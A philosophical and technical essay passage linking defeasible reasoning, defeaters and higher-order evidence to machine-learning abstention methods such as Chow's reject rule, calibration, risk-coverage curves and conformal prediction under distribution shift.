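These rules treat every reason as equally strong. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, lets reasons vary in strength and argues that a defeater too weak to block an inference can still reduce the support for its conclusion. He also came to accept that several defeaters, each too weak to block an inference alone, can sometimes block it together.

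### When a narrower class overrides a broader one

Many defeasible inferences rest on a frequency. Under Pollock's rule for these inferences, if more than half of the Fs are G, then the fact that something is F is a prima facie reason to believe it is G, and a higher proportion makes the reason stronger. Suppose 95% of the birds in a zoo can fly. If we know only that Tweety is one of these birds, we may infer that Tweety can fly. Then we learn that Tweety is one of the zoo's penguins, and that none of them can fly.

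Pollock analyses the change in two steps. First, knowing that the proportion among penguins differs from the proportion among birds undercuts the inference from the 95%. He calls this a subproperty defeater. Second, the penguin figure supports a new inference, that Tweety does not fly. The first step can occur without the second. If the narrower class were birds with an injured wing, and we knew only that fewer of them fly than of birds in general, we would have to drop the 95% without having another number to use.

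Some theorists generalize this into a principle of specificity, on which, when two arguments conflict, the conclusion of the one using more specific information should always be accepted. Pollock rejects this as a general principle, arguing that every convincing example belongs to one of a few special kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning from frequencies, that require us to use all the relevant evidence.

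The inheritance networks that Horty, Richmond Thomason and David Touretzky developed for computers link individuals to classes and classes to properties. They do build in specificity, since a link from a narrower class takes priority. But they cannot represent an undercutting defeater. If a network contains the information that an elephant looks grey, adding that the observer's colour vision is unreliable cannot block the conclusion that the elephant is grey. Blocking it requires information that the elephant is some other colour.

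### Reiter's default rule

In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter gave defeasible inference a form that a program could use. A default rule is written

α : β₁, …, βₙ / γ

*Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* gives the names of its parts. α is the prerequisite, the βs are the justifications, and γ is the consequent. If the system has established α, and each β is consistent with everything it ends up believing, it may conclude γ. The word "justification" is misleading here, because the system needs no evidence for a β. It only needs to have no conclusion that contradicts it. A stable set of conclusions that the system can reach by these rules is called an extension. For "birds fly" the rule is

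Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

**A bird.** The system knows only that Tweety is a bird. Nothing contradicts "Tweety flies", so the system concludes that Tweety flies.

The system's knowledge base also contains the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguins fly. These facts entail that Tweety does not fly, which contradicts the default's justification, so the default does not apply.

The case becomes harder if "penguins don't fly" is itself only a default. Both rules then have their prerequisites met, and there are two extensions, one in which Tweety flies and one in which Tweety does not. Nothing in Reiter's logic favours the narrower class. The programmer has to write the exception into the rule for birds:

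Bird(x) : Flies(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) / Flies(x)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". With this change, only the penguin rule applies, and one extension remains. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, showed that this problem is common. Defaults that look fine individually can produce strange conclusions together, and the rules that prevent this are considerably more complex.

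Suppose we see a bird at dusk and can't tell whether it is a penguin. Under the revised rule, the system still concludes that it flies, because "it is not a penguin" is consistent with what the system knows. The system would reach the same conclusion if it knew that the bird was not a penguin.

Now suppose that we can't tell whether the thing is a bird at all. The system would have to infer this from its appearance, perhaps by the rule

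LooksLikeBird(x) : Bird(x) ∧ ¬PoorView(x) / Bird(x)

If the system has information that the view is poor, this rule does not apply. "It is a bird" is never established, so the rule about flying lacks its prerequisite and the system reaches no conclusion about flying. The poor view is an undercutting defeater. Pollock notes that the two theories match closely. A prima facie reason P for Q, with possible defeaters R₁ to Rₙ, corresponds to the default P : ¬R₁, …, ¬Rₙ / Q.

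To make the system withhold in the first dusk case, someone would have to add "the kind of bird is clear" as a condition of the rule and give the system a way to detect when that condition isn't met. A system using Reiter's logic withholds only for doubts that the rule's author thought to include. John McCarthy used a more general device called circumscription. The rule becomes "birds that are not abnormal fly", separate statements list what makes a bird abnormal, and the system assumes as few abnormalities as its facts allow. Someone still has to supply that list, but a detector that measures how unfamiliar an input is could mark it as abnormal even when nobody has described that kind of abnormality in advance.

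Pollock uses an example to show another weakness of Reiter's default logic. Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, and we know that Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants. If we infer that the elephant is pink, that conclusion undercuts the inference we used to reach it. Under Pollock's theory, we reject "the elephant is pink" and keep everything else. In default logic, the case has no extension, so unrelated conclusions lose their support too.

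### Quakers, Republicans and ties

The standard example of conflicting defaults is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. As defaults:

Quaker(x) : Pacifist(x) / Pacifist(x)

Republican(x) : ¬Pacifist(x) / ¬Pacifist(x)

Whichever rule the system applies first blocks the other, so there are two extensions. The system can't use specificity to choose between them, because neither group is part of the other.

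A skeptical system accepts only what holds in every extension, so it draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism. A credulous system picks one extension and accepts everything in it. Horty (2002) describes a milder credulous option, in which the system reports that there is good reason to believe that Nixon is a pacifist and also good reason to believe that he isn't. In 1987 Touretzky, Horty and Thomason objected both to programs that chose a conclusion about Nixon arbitrarily and to those that reported both conclusions as true, since neither kind could detect that the information was ambiguous.

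Pollock thinks credulous reasoners are wrong. Suppose Smith tells you that it is raining and Jones, whom you trust just as much, tells you that it is sunny. If you said you had no better reason to believe Smith than Jones but had chosen to believe Smith, nobody would think you rational. In Pollock's theory, the two conclusions defeat each other, so you should believe neither.

Defenders of credulous systems answer that an agent often has to do something. When two picnic sites are equally good, picking one at random is better than staying at home. Pollock agrees about the picnic but points to a doctor whose evidence is evenly divided between two diseases. If both are mild when left alone and the wrong treatment is dangerous, the doctor should not pick one at random and treat it. A system that settled the tie before considering what to do couldn't distinguish the doctor's case from the picnic.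 A system should instead record the tie and use it in a separate decision about how to act. This seems right to me as a matter of design, because a system that replaces a tie with a confident answer loses the information that a later step would need to withhold.

### Does undercutting depend on knowing one's own grounds?

On Pollock's account, information about the lamps undercuts the inference whether or not we think about how we formed our belief. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon challenged this with the case of a milk taster, which McGrath (2021) retells with slight changes in *Undercutting Defeat*. The taster believes she judges milk by taste alone, but she actually judges it entirely by smell. She smells a batch and concludes it is fine. Someone then tells her, wrongly, that she is hallucinating smells.

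She now has a reason to think her experience of the smell doesn't guarantee good milk, and under Pollock's definition that reason is an undercutting defeater. Sturgeon thinks her belief remains justified, because she doesn't realize it depends on smell. He concludes that doubts about a source undercut a belief only if the person also thinks the belief comes from that source. Rebutting defeaters don't require this further belief, so on his view the two kinds of defeat work in fundamentally different ways.

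Albert Casullo rejects that conclusion in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018). As McGrath presents it, Casullo's argument concerns a person who has equally strong grounds for and against a claim. If the grounds cancel out without the person having any belief about their strength, it is unclear why undercutting should require a belief about what the person's grounds are. Juan Comesaña objects that Sturgeon has changed the subject. On Sturgeon's view, doubts about taste would undercut the taster's belief even though she never uses taste, so the defeater has nothing to do with her actual grounds.

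McGrath defends Pollock where one belief rests on another. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 Texan voters how they will vote, 87% say Republican, and the pollster infers that roughly 87% of Texans will vote Republican. The pollster then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping coins. The inference fails because there is now reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion, even if the pollster has no thoughts about their own mind. Where a belief comes straight from experience, as the taster's does, McGrath sides with Sturgeon. The only comparable defeater there is a reason to think that one's own belief has an unreliable basis, which he calls higher-order defeat.

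McGrath acknowledges that this has an odd consequence. If we see directly that a wall is red, learning about strange lighting could defeat our belief only in combination with a belief about how we formed it. He takes this as a sign that less of our perceptual knowledge is direct than philosophers commonly think.

A system that does not record which outputs depend on which inputs may receive a warning and still release the answer that the warning concerns. An engineer can avoid much of this problem by adding such a record. For example, a warning that a camera lens is dirty should block conclusions drawn from that camera but not those drawn from radar.

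### The pilot short of oxygen

Some evidence is about the reasoner. The main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* is Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised plane and wondering whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps strongly support one answer or the other. She calculates that she has enough, which is what the readings support. Then she notices her altitude. Pilots at that height risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs their reasoning while they still feel clear-headed, and those who make such calculations there get the right answer only half the time.

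Hypoxia has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, so should Aisha become less confident that she has enough?

The case looks like undercutting, but philosophers have pointed out several differences. Someone who learns about the red lamps can still think that the wall's appearance was good evidence and that they responded to it sensibly, but Aisha has to doubt whether her readings ever supported her conclusion. The lamps also give reason to doubt only the belief that the wall is red, whereas hypoxia would have given Aisha equal reason to doubt the opposite conclusion. Finally, a colleague on the ground with the same readings would have no reason to doubt them.

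The first argument for lowering her confidence is that heading out over the Pacific would be reckless. She also cannot answer the doubt by checking her conclusion against the same calculation and deciding that, because she got it right, she must be immune to hypoxia. Defenders of lower confidence therefore hold that she must set the calculation aside. On one common version of this view, her confidence should match the reliability she would expect of a pilot in her condition, which is 50%.

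The argument against Aisha lowering her confidence is that her readings have not changed. If they entail that she has enough fuel, they still entail it after she looks at the altimeter, so lowering her confidence means disregarding good evidence. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio adds that any rule for when Aisha should doubt her reasoning could itself come under doubt, which would require a further rule, and so on. If the series stops at a rule that nothing can defeat, it is unclear why Aisha's original rule couldn't have had that status.

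Aisha could stay confident that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Sophie Horowitz objects that after many such flights, Aisha could count up her supposed successes and conclude that hypoxia had never affected her, which is absurd. Aisha could instead stay confident by dismissing the warning altogether, but this looks dogmatic.

Miriam Schoenfield's earlier work offers a way to accommodate both sides by noting that the best plan to follow perfectly may differ from the best plan to adopt. Someone who must leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late does better to plan on leaving at 10. Similarly, "believe what the readings support" is the best plan for a pilot who carries it out without error. But if 100 pilots adopt it at Aisha's altitude, about 50 will reach the wrong conclusion and feel as sure as the rest. The plan to adopt matters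 more for deciding when to withhold, because the pilots who reasoned well have no independent way to tell that they did. Horowitz objects that if plans are judged by their results, "have a sandwich before reasoning" also counts as a good plan, though it isn't a rule about evidence.

Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, shows why the case is awkward for standard probability theory. Before looking at a wall, a person with faulty colour vision can think that it is probably red if it looks red, but only 50% likely to be red if it looks red and their colour vision is no better than chance. When they learn about the fault, ordinary updating brings them back to 50%. A pilot on the ground, however, thinks that certain readings would make it very likely that there is enough fuel, regardless of the later state of her brain. By ordinary updating, she should therefore stay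 confident when she learns of the hypoxia.

She might try to treat her own reasoning as an instrument whose output is "these readings support enough fuel". The warning can return her to 50% only if she starts out undecided about whether the readings support that answer. But then she should also be undecided about the fuel when she has the readings alone. The readings by themselves would then support neither answer, so she has reason to think her instrument's output is false. Schoenfield concludes that the approach is incoherent as long as the pilot's uncertainty is about what it is rational to believe.

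Schoenfield's alternative distinguishes the opinion a person would give at once from the one they would reach after careful reflection. When giving the quick opinion, a person normally trusts the reflective one as they would an expert's, and news of hypoxia removes that trust. They are then unsure how reliable their reflection is under these conditions, not what rationality requires. Schoenfield offers this as a description of what people do and does not claim that it fits an ideally rational agent. Someone reading a learned system's output is in a simpler position than the pilot, because they can treat the output as an instrument reading from the start and ask how often such readings are right.

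Graf (2025), in *The No Defeater Clause*, proposes a general condition that a belief is free of defeat only if the person has enough evidence that the total relevant evidence supports it, and properly bases the belief on that evidence. Graf argues that this demands little of the believer when we understand evidence and basing correctly. The condition seems to count against Aisha, because her only grounds for thinking that the readings support her conclusion come from the calculation now in doubt. Someone who thinks that a sound calculation remains good evidence at any altitude would disagree.

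### Whether a mere possibility of error is enough

It is always possible that a wall looks red only because a hidden red lamp is shining on it. If that possibility alone defeated the inference that the wall is red, every defeasible inference would be defeated, since the premises of any such inference can be true while the conclusion is false. For Pollock, an undercutting defeater must instead be a reason to think that the premise doesn't guarantee the conclusion in the present circumstances.

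Philosophers disagree about whether we need independent justification for ruling out potential defeaters in order for experience to justify a belief. Moretti and Piazza contrast Crispin Wright, who holds that we do, with Pryor, who holds that we don't. A similar choice arises for doubts about one's own reasoning. Katia Vavova and David Christensen distinguish revising a belief whenever we lack good independent reason to trust ourselves from revising it when we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken. They argue that the first rule leads to scepticism about nearly everything and the second does not. For a system that has to answer some questions, this is a good reason to require a specific ground for doubt.

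Known odds of error can also affect what we should believe. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. Pollock argues that we should believe only that any given ticket will very probably lose, even though it seems reasonable to believe that it will lose. If we believed outright that it would lose, we should refuse to buy it whatever the prize. Yet a one-dollar ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars is worth buying. We can still be highly confident that the ticket will lose, but the small chance of error means we shouldn't treat that as certain when the stakes are high. Henry Kyburg and others, however, think the outright belief is reasonable.

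Defeaters can also go unnoticed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes Henry, who sees a real barn in a town that, unknown to him, is full of fake ones. On the usual view, the fakes prevent him from knowing that he sees a barn, but his belief is still justified because he has no reason for suspicion.

Graf argues that ignorance is not always an excuse. He discusses Hilary Kornblith's example of a stubborn physicist who presents a pet theory at a conference and pays no attention to colleagues' devastating criticism. The physicist never takes in the objection, but should. Graf contrasts him with a careful person who believes, from school and an old biology book, that we taste sweetness mainly with the tip of the tongue. A quick search would correct the mistake, but the belief still seems justified.

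The absence of a warning is therefore evidence that nothing is wrong only if a problem would probably have triggered a warning. A classifier with no check for unfamiliar inputs is more like the physicist than like Henry. No reason for doubt ever registers, because nobody designed the classifier to detect one.

### Suspending judgement

An undercutting defeater takes away a reason for the conclusion without supplying a reason against it, so it does not call for belief in the opposite. The arithmetic that Schoenfield gives for instruments makes this precise. Suppose an instrument reports that a claim is true. If *p* is the probability of the claim before the reading, and *r* is the chance that the instrument reports correctly whether the claim is true or false, the probability after the reading is

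pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

Applied to three starting points, the formula gives:

| Reliability of the instrument | Starting at 80% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 90% | 8% |
| 70% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| 50% (no better than chance) | 80% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% (usually wrong) | 31% | 10% | 0.1% |

If we learn that the instrument is no better than chance, our confidence should return to what it was before the reading. A reading is evidence for the opposite of what it reports only if the instrument is wrong more often than right, and learning that it is would be a rebutting defeater.

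The probability before a reading need not be 50%. If a test for a rare disease turns out to be worthless, a patient who tested positive goes back to the 1% chance they had before, and can still be fairly sure they don't have the disease. When a reading is undercut, we should suspend judgement about the question only if the remaining evidence doesn't settle it.

In work from the 2010s, Jane Friedman argued that suspending judgement is an attitude towards a question, not just the absence of a belief. Someone who has never thought about whether Nixon was a pacifist has no belief about it but hasn't suspended judgement. For Friedman, a person who suspends judgement treats the question as open and is still in some sense inquiring into it. Critics reply that people can suspend judgement on a question they have given up trying to answer. Even so, a system that marks a question as open differs from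 one that returns nothing because it crashed, and only the first can go on to ask for what it needs.

### Unfamiliarity as a reason for doubt

A warning that an input is unlike the training data has the form of an undercutting defeater. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier labels a picture "cat" and a detector reports that the picture is unfamiliar. The report weakens the inference from the label to the animal, but it isn't evidence that the animal isn't a cat, since the picture might show a cat at night. Learning that the picture shows a fox would be a rebutting defeater, because it would show that the label is false.

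The warning also resembles hypoxia in that it would have cast the same doubt on the answer "dog" and concerns this particular classifier. There may be no reason to doubt the answer of a model trained on night-time pictures, or of a person looking at the screen.

By the arithmetic above, a classifier whose output had become worthless should fall back on how common cats and dogs are, not switch to the other label. Kang and colleagues found that neural networks' predictions drift in this direction, towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input, though they often stop far short of it.

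Networks get many unfamiliar inputs right, so most warnings do not make an output worthless. Suppose, for example, that a classifier is right on 95% of all inputs but on only 70% of those that the detector flags. Under Pollock's rule for narrower classes, the 70% replaces the 95% for a flagged input. If nobody has measured accuracy on flagged inputs, the 95% still doesn't apply to them, but there is no figure to replace it. Even when the 70% is known, whether to release the answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

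## Weighing the cost of an error against the cost of not answering

The harm of a mistake has to be compared with the harm of giving no answer. If a program that reads X-rays abstains, a patient may wait another week for a diagnosis, whereas if a spam filter leaves a message unsorted, its user loses a few seconds. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines for reading printed characters, turned this comparison into a rule, which he analysed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

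### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs *a*. If the system's best answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. The system should therefore answer only if 1 − p is no greater than *a*, which is the same as

p ≥ 1 − a

If a = 0.1, an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, and the threshold for answering is a 0.9 chance of being right. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.05, so the system should give it. An answer with an 80% chance has an expected loss of 0.2, twice that of abstaining. The same arithmetic applies to tests that deduct marks for wrong answers, including some for language models.

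The system doesn't always need an exact probability. With two labels and a = 0.2, it can answer "positive" once it determines that the probability of that label is above 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, knowing whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96 would not change the decision. The cost of abstaining can also vary between inputs, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). The same model could then have a threshold of 0.9 for a routine scan and 0.7 for an emergency, where waiting does more harm.

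If some errors are worse than others, a single confidence threshold no longer works. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general rule, which is to find the answer with the smallest expected loss and abstain if that loss is greater than the loss from abstaining. Suppose the loss is 10 for missing a disease, 1 for a false alarm, and 0.5 for referring the patient to a specialist. If the probability of disease is 10%, "healthy" is 90% likely to be right but has an expected loss of 1, and "ill" has an expected loss of 0.9, so the program should refer the patient. If the probability of disease is 60%, "ill" is only 60% likely to be right, but its expected loss is 0.4, so the program should give that answer.

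### When the stated probability is wrong

Chow proved that his rule is optimal if the probabilities are known exactly. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, stress that real systems have only estimates of them.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of a = 0.1, so the system answers when the model's probability of being correct is above 0.9. On some inputs unlike its training data, the model assigns its answers a probability of 0.95 but gets only 70% of them right. The system answers, and its expected loss is 0.3 per input, compared with 0.1 for abstaining. If a were 0.4, the same overconfidence would do no harm, because the threshold would be 0.6 and the system should answer at either 0.95 or 0.7.

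Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class, because a model may overestimate the probability of one class and underestimate that of another. On remote-sensing images of English farmland, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at the same rate of abstention. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used for scoring, which favours the rule with more thresholds.

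A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when it states a probability of 0.7, it should be right 70% of the time. To measure miscalibration, engineers group predictions by stated confidence and calculate the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides a network's raw scores by a constant before the softmax. Engineers choose the constant using held-out data, so it may not suit inputs from elsewhere. The model in the example could have been perfectly calibrated until its inputs changed.

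Calibration alone doesn't make abstention useful either. In the first section's invented example, the predictor gets 84 of 100 cases right. If it assigns 84% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate the likely errors from the rest.

### The risk-coverage curve

To see how well a confidence score separates them, we can rank the inputs by confidence and start with a threshold so high that the system answers only the top-ranked input. As we lower the threshold, the system answers the others one at a time, and the risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The three thresholds in the first section's table give three points on such a curve. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 result for a real network by Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv. At 60% coverage of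 ImageNet, the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for only 2% of the images it answered.

A perfect ranking of the 100 cases would put all 84 right answers first, so the risk would stay at zero up to 84% coverage and then rise to 16% at full coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the gap between this ideal and the actual curve. In the example, the gap is 10 percentage points at 80% coverage. Some of the gap may be unavoidable because some inputs are ambiguous. Another part comes from ranking inputs in the wrong order, and recalibration that keeps the order cannot reduce it.

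Temperature scaling can slightly change how answers rank by confidence. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests of three networks on CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. The gap grew as the test images became more corrupted, so confidence became a worse guide to which answers to withhold.

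The best point on the curve depends on *a*. For the 100 invented cases, the total costs are:

| Cost of abstaining | No threshold | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 18 | 26 |

Many organisations can't assign a value to *a*, because they measure the harm from errors and from abstentions in different units, such as injuries and staff hours. Franc and colleagues analyse two alternatives. One sets a maximum selective risk and answers as many inputs as possible, and the other sets a minimum coverage and minimises the risk. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a threshold on expected loss. An organisation that sets a maximum risk has therefore implicitly set a value for *a*.

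### Comparing an input with past successes and errors

The best possible ranking orders inputs by the ratio of two probability densities. Let p_c(x) be the density of an input x among the inputs the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. Of all the rules that withhold the same share of right answers, the one that releases the fewest wrong answers accepts x when p_c(x) / p_w(x) is above a threshold. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives this rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1930s result about choosing between two hypotheses, which here are that the classifier is right about x and that it is wrong.

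This is Chow's rule in another form. If the classifier is right on a share π of all inputs, Bayes' theorem turns p ≥ 1 − a into

p_c(x) / p_w(x) ≥ [(1 − a) / a] × [(1 − π) / π]

With a = 0.1, the ratio must be at least 1.7 if overall accuracy is 84%, and at least 6 if it is 60%. So when a shift lowers the classifier's overall accuracy, the old threshold can be too low even if the ratio is still correct.

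Since the two densities are unknown, Heng and Soh approximate their ratio. They take the features a network computes for its training images and group them by whether the network classified the image correctly. One of their scores compares a new input's distances to its nearest neighbours in each group, and is higher when the input is closer to the correctly classified images. They also combine this score with the gap between the network's two largest raw outputs, a measure from earlier work.

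The experiments tested the scores on two image classifiers, CLIP and EVA, using ordinary ImageNet photographs mixed with shifted images such as sketches and corrupted pictures, and on a smaller language model using Amazon reviews under covariate shift. The table gives selective risk as a percentage, averaged over all coverage levels, and lower is better.

| Confidence score | CLIP | EVA | Amazon reviews |
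|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 8.4 | 5.4 | 13.9 |
| Gap between the two largest raw outputs | 5.7 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| Distance to training examples | 9.8 | 5.6 | 21.3 |
| Distance to successes compared with errors | 5.9 | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| That comparison combined with the gap | 5.0 | 4.0 | 13.8 |

On CLIP, separating past successes from past errors cut the distance score's average risk by 40%. The gap between raw outputs did slightly better than this separation alone and needs no stored examples. On the reviews, the combination was barely better than the softmax probability.

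The lemma guarantees the best ranking only if the densities describe the inputs the system will receive. Heng and Soh estimated the densities from labelled training examples, so the improvement on these shifts may not carry over to others.

### When a higher threshold makes things worse

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that a system's accuracy on the inputs it answers never falls as its confidence threshold rises if and only if there are no inversion zones. An inversion zone is a band of confidence in which the system is right more often than it is above that band. If one exists, a stricter threshold can make the system less accurate on the inputs it answers, although we would expect the opposite.

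Suppose a system is right on 45 of the 50 cases where its confidence is between 0.7 and 0.9, but on only 40 of the 50 where its confidence is above 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 gives an accuracy of 85%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the more accurate half of these answers and lowers accuracy to 80%.

Doku looked for this problem in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and based the confidence score on how many ratings the system already had for the user or film. For users new to the system, withholding the least confident 25% of predictions reduced the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error, from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. Doku also trained the system on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones. Withholding 10% of those predictions reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035.

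Doku's explanation is that the number of past ratings measures how much data the system has, but a user with a long record may still have changed taste. Choosing new thresholds on recent ratings didn't help, because the ranking itself was wrong. Ranking predictions by how much five models disagreed worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 when the system withheld 25% of them.

These differences are small, and Doku acknowledges that the evidence of failure comes mainly from this one test. But an engineer can easily run the check by grouping recent labelled cases by confidence and seeing whether accuracy rises from each group to the next.

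### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, can work with a poor confidence score. It returns a set of labels rather than a single answer, and the set has a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the right label. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a version that fits a model on one part of the data and calibrates it on the other.

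Suppose a classifier chooses between cat, dog and rabbit, and we have nine calibration pictures. We want its prediction set to contain the right label at least 80% of the time.

1. For each calibration picture, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct label from 1. A high score means that the model gave the correct label little probability.
2. Sort the scores. Say they are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85.
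3. Multiply 80% by the number of pictures plus one, rounding up if necessary. This gives 8, and the eighth score is 0.60.
4. For a new picture, keep every label whose score would be at most 0.60, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.40.

| New picture | Cat | Dog | Rabbit | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | cat |
| B | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | cat, dog |
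| C | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | none |

A designer could make the system answer when the set contains exactly one label, as for picture A, and abstain otherwise.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the cases doesn't affect their probability, which we also made when pooling the pump's mornings. If the new picture is exchangeable with the nine calibration pictures, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model tends to produce larger sets. The procedure also needs enough calibration data to rule out any labels. For a target of 95%, step 3 requires the tenth-lowest score, but there are only nine, so the procedure has to keep every label.

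The guarantee covers all inputs together and does not limit selective risk. Suppose the target is 90% and there are 100 inputs. Fifty get a set of two labels that includes the right one, and the other fifty get a single label, which is wrong for ten of them. The sets meet the target, but a system that answers only the single-label cases is wrong 20% of the time. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested two language-model systems on shifted inputs, and conformal sets with a 10% error target led to error rates of 24.5% and 12.1% on the inputs answered.

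### What weighting can recover after a shift

If night-time pictures tend to have higher scores and are more common in use than in the calibration data, a new picture's score is more likely to rank near the top. The chance that it is among the lowest eight then drops below 80%.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues measured this effect in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), using 1,503 records of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They predicted a range for the noise level instead of a set of labels, and aimed for ranges that contained the true value 90% of the time. The ranges did so 90.2% of the time without a shift, and 82.2% of the time after the researchers changed which inputs were common.

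Their remedy is to weight each calibration score by how much more common that kind of input is in use than in the calibration data. In the picture example, suppose the two highest scores, 0.60 and 0.85, came from night-time pictures, and the ratio of night-time to daytime pictures is three times as high in use as in the calibration data. Each daytime picture then gets a weight of 1 and each night-time picture a weight of 3. If the new picture was also taken at night, the total weight is 7 + 6 + 3 = 16, and the threshold is the score at which the running total of the weights reaches 80% of that, or 12.8. The running total is 10 at 0.60 and 13 at 0.85, so the threshold rises to 0.85. The procedure now keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.15, and picture C gets all three labels.

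On the wing sections, weighting raised the success rate to 90.8% with the true weights and to 91.0% with weights estimated by training a classifier to tell the new inputs from the old ones. But unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. By the researchers' formula, the nine weighted pictures carry about as much information as seven unweighted ones. Larger prediction sets are also less useful, and *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that a guaranteed range may be too wide to inform a decision.

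Weighting works for covariate shift only if every kind of input that occurs in use had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. If a kind of input was rare there, the procedure can still give a sensible result. Suppose all nine calibration pictures have a weight of 1 and the new picture has a weight of 50. The calibration pictures then carry less than 80% of the total weight, so the procedure keeps every label, and a system that answers only when one label remains will abstain.

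This depends on knowing that the weight is 50. In about 2% of the cases in the wing-section experiment, one of the estimation methods gave a 100% probability that an input came from the new data, which implies an infinite weight. The researchers avoided this by capping the estimated probability at 99%. The cap keeps the weight finite, but it means treating an input that may have no counterpart in the calibration data as if it had one.

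If a classifier's only labels are cat, dog and rabbit, weighting by input can't help it with a fox, because no set of those labels contains the right one. Guarantees under arbitrary distribution shift need another approach, such as answering only where all the hypotheses consistent with the training data agree.

### Do scientists have to judge the costs?

Philosophers of science discuss the same trade-off as inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid judging how bad an error would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on the consequences of a mistake. We want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of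 a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave decisions to others, without accepting or rejecting hypotheses themselves. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician deciding whether to inoculate a child and a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey face different losses, so no single verdict on the vaccine can suit both. On this view, a learned system should report a calibrated probability, and each user should apply their own value of *a*.

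Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.95 is the right figure, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. That answer seems less convincing for a learned system, because users treat its stated probability as a claim about how often it is right. When that claim was false in the earlier example, users lost 0.3 per answer instead of 0.1.

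In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas defended Rudner's conclusion by examining choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. In one of her cases, research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancerous raises the chance that regulators will restrict a harmless dose, while counting them as benign raises the chance that regulators will permit a harmful one. Either choice affects the probability the scientists later report. Douglas holds that scientists should consider these consequences when deciding how much evidence is enough, but should never treat a preference for some result as evidence for it.

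Gregor Betz has objected that scientists can avoid such judgements by hedging. They could, for instance, report that the slides are ambiguous and give a range of results. This works if the range is narrow enough to be useful, but someone still has to decide which readings of the slides are reasonable enough to include.

The designers of a learned system make similar choices when they label ambiguous training examples and select the calibration data. I think Jeffrey's proposal is still worth following where possible, because a reported probability lets each user decide based on how bad an error would be for them compared with getting no answer. But users can't undo the designers' choices by changing the probability threshold at which they accept an answer.

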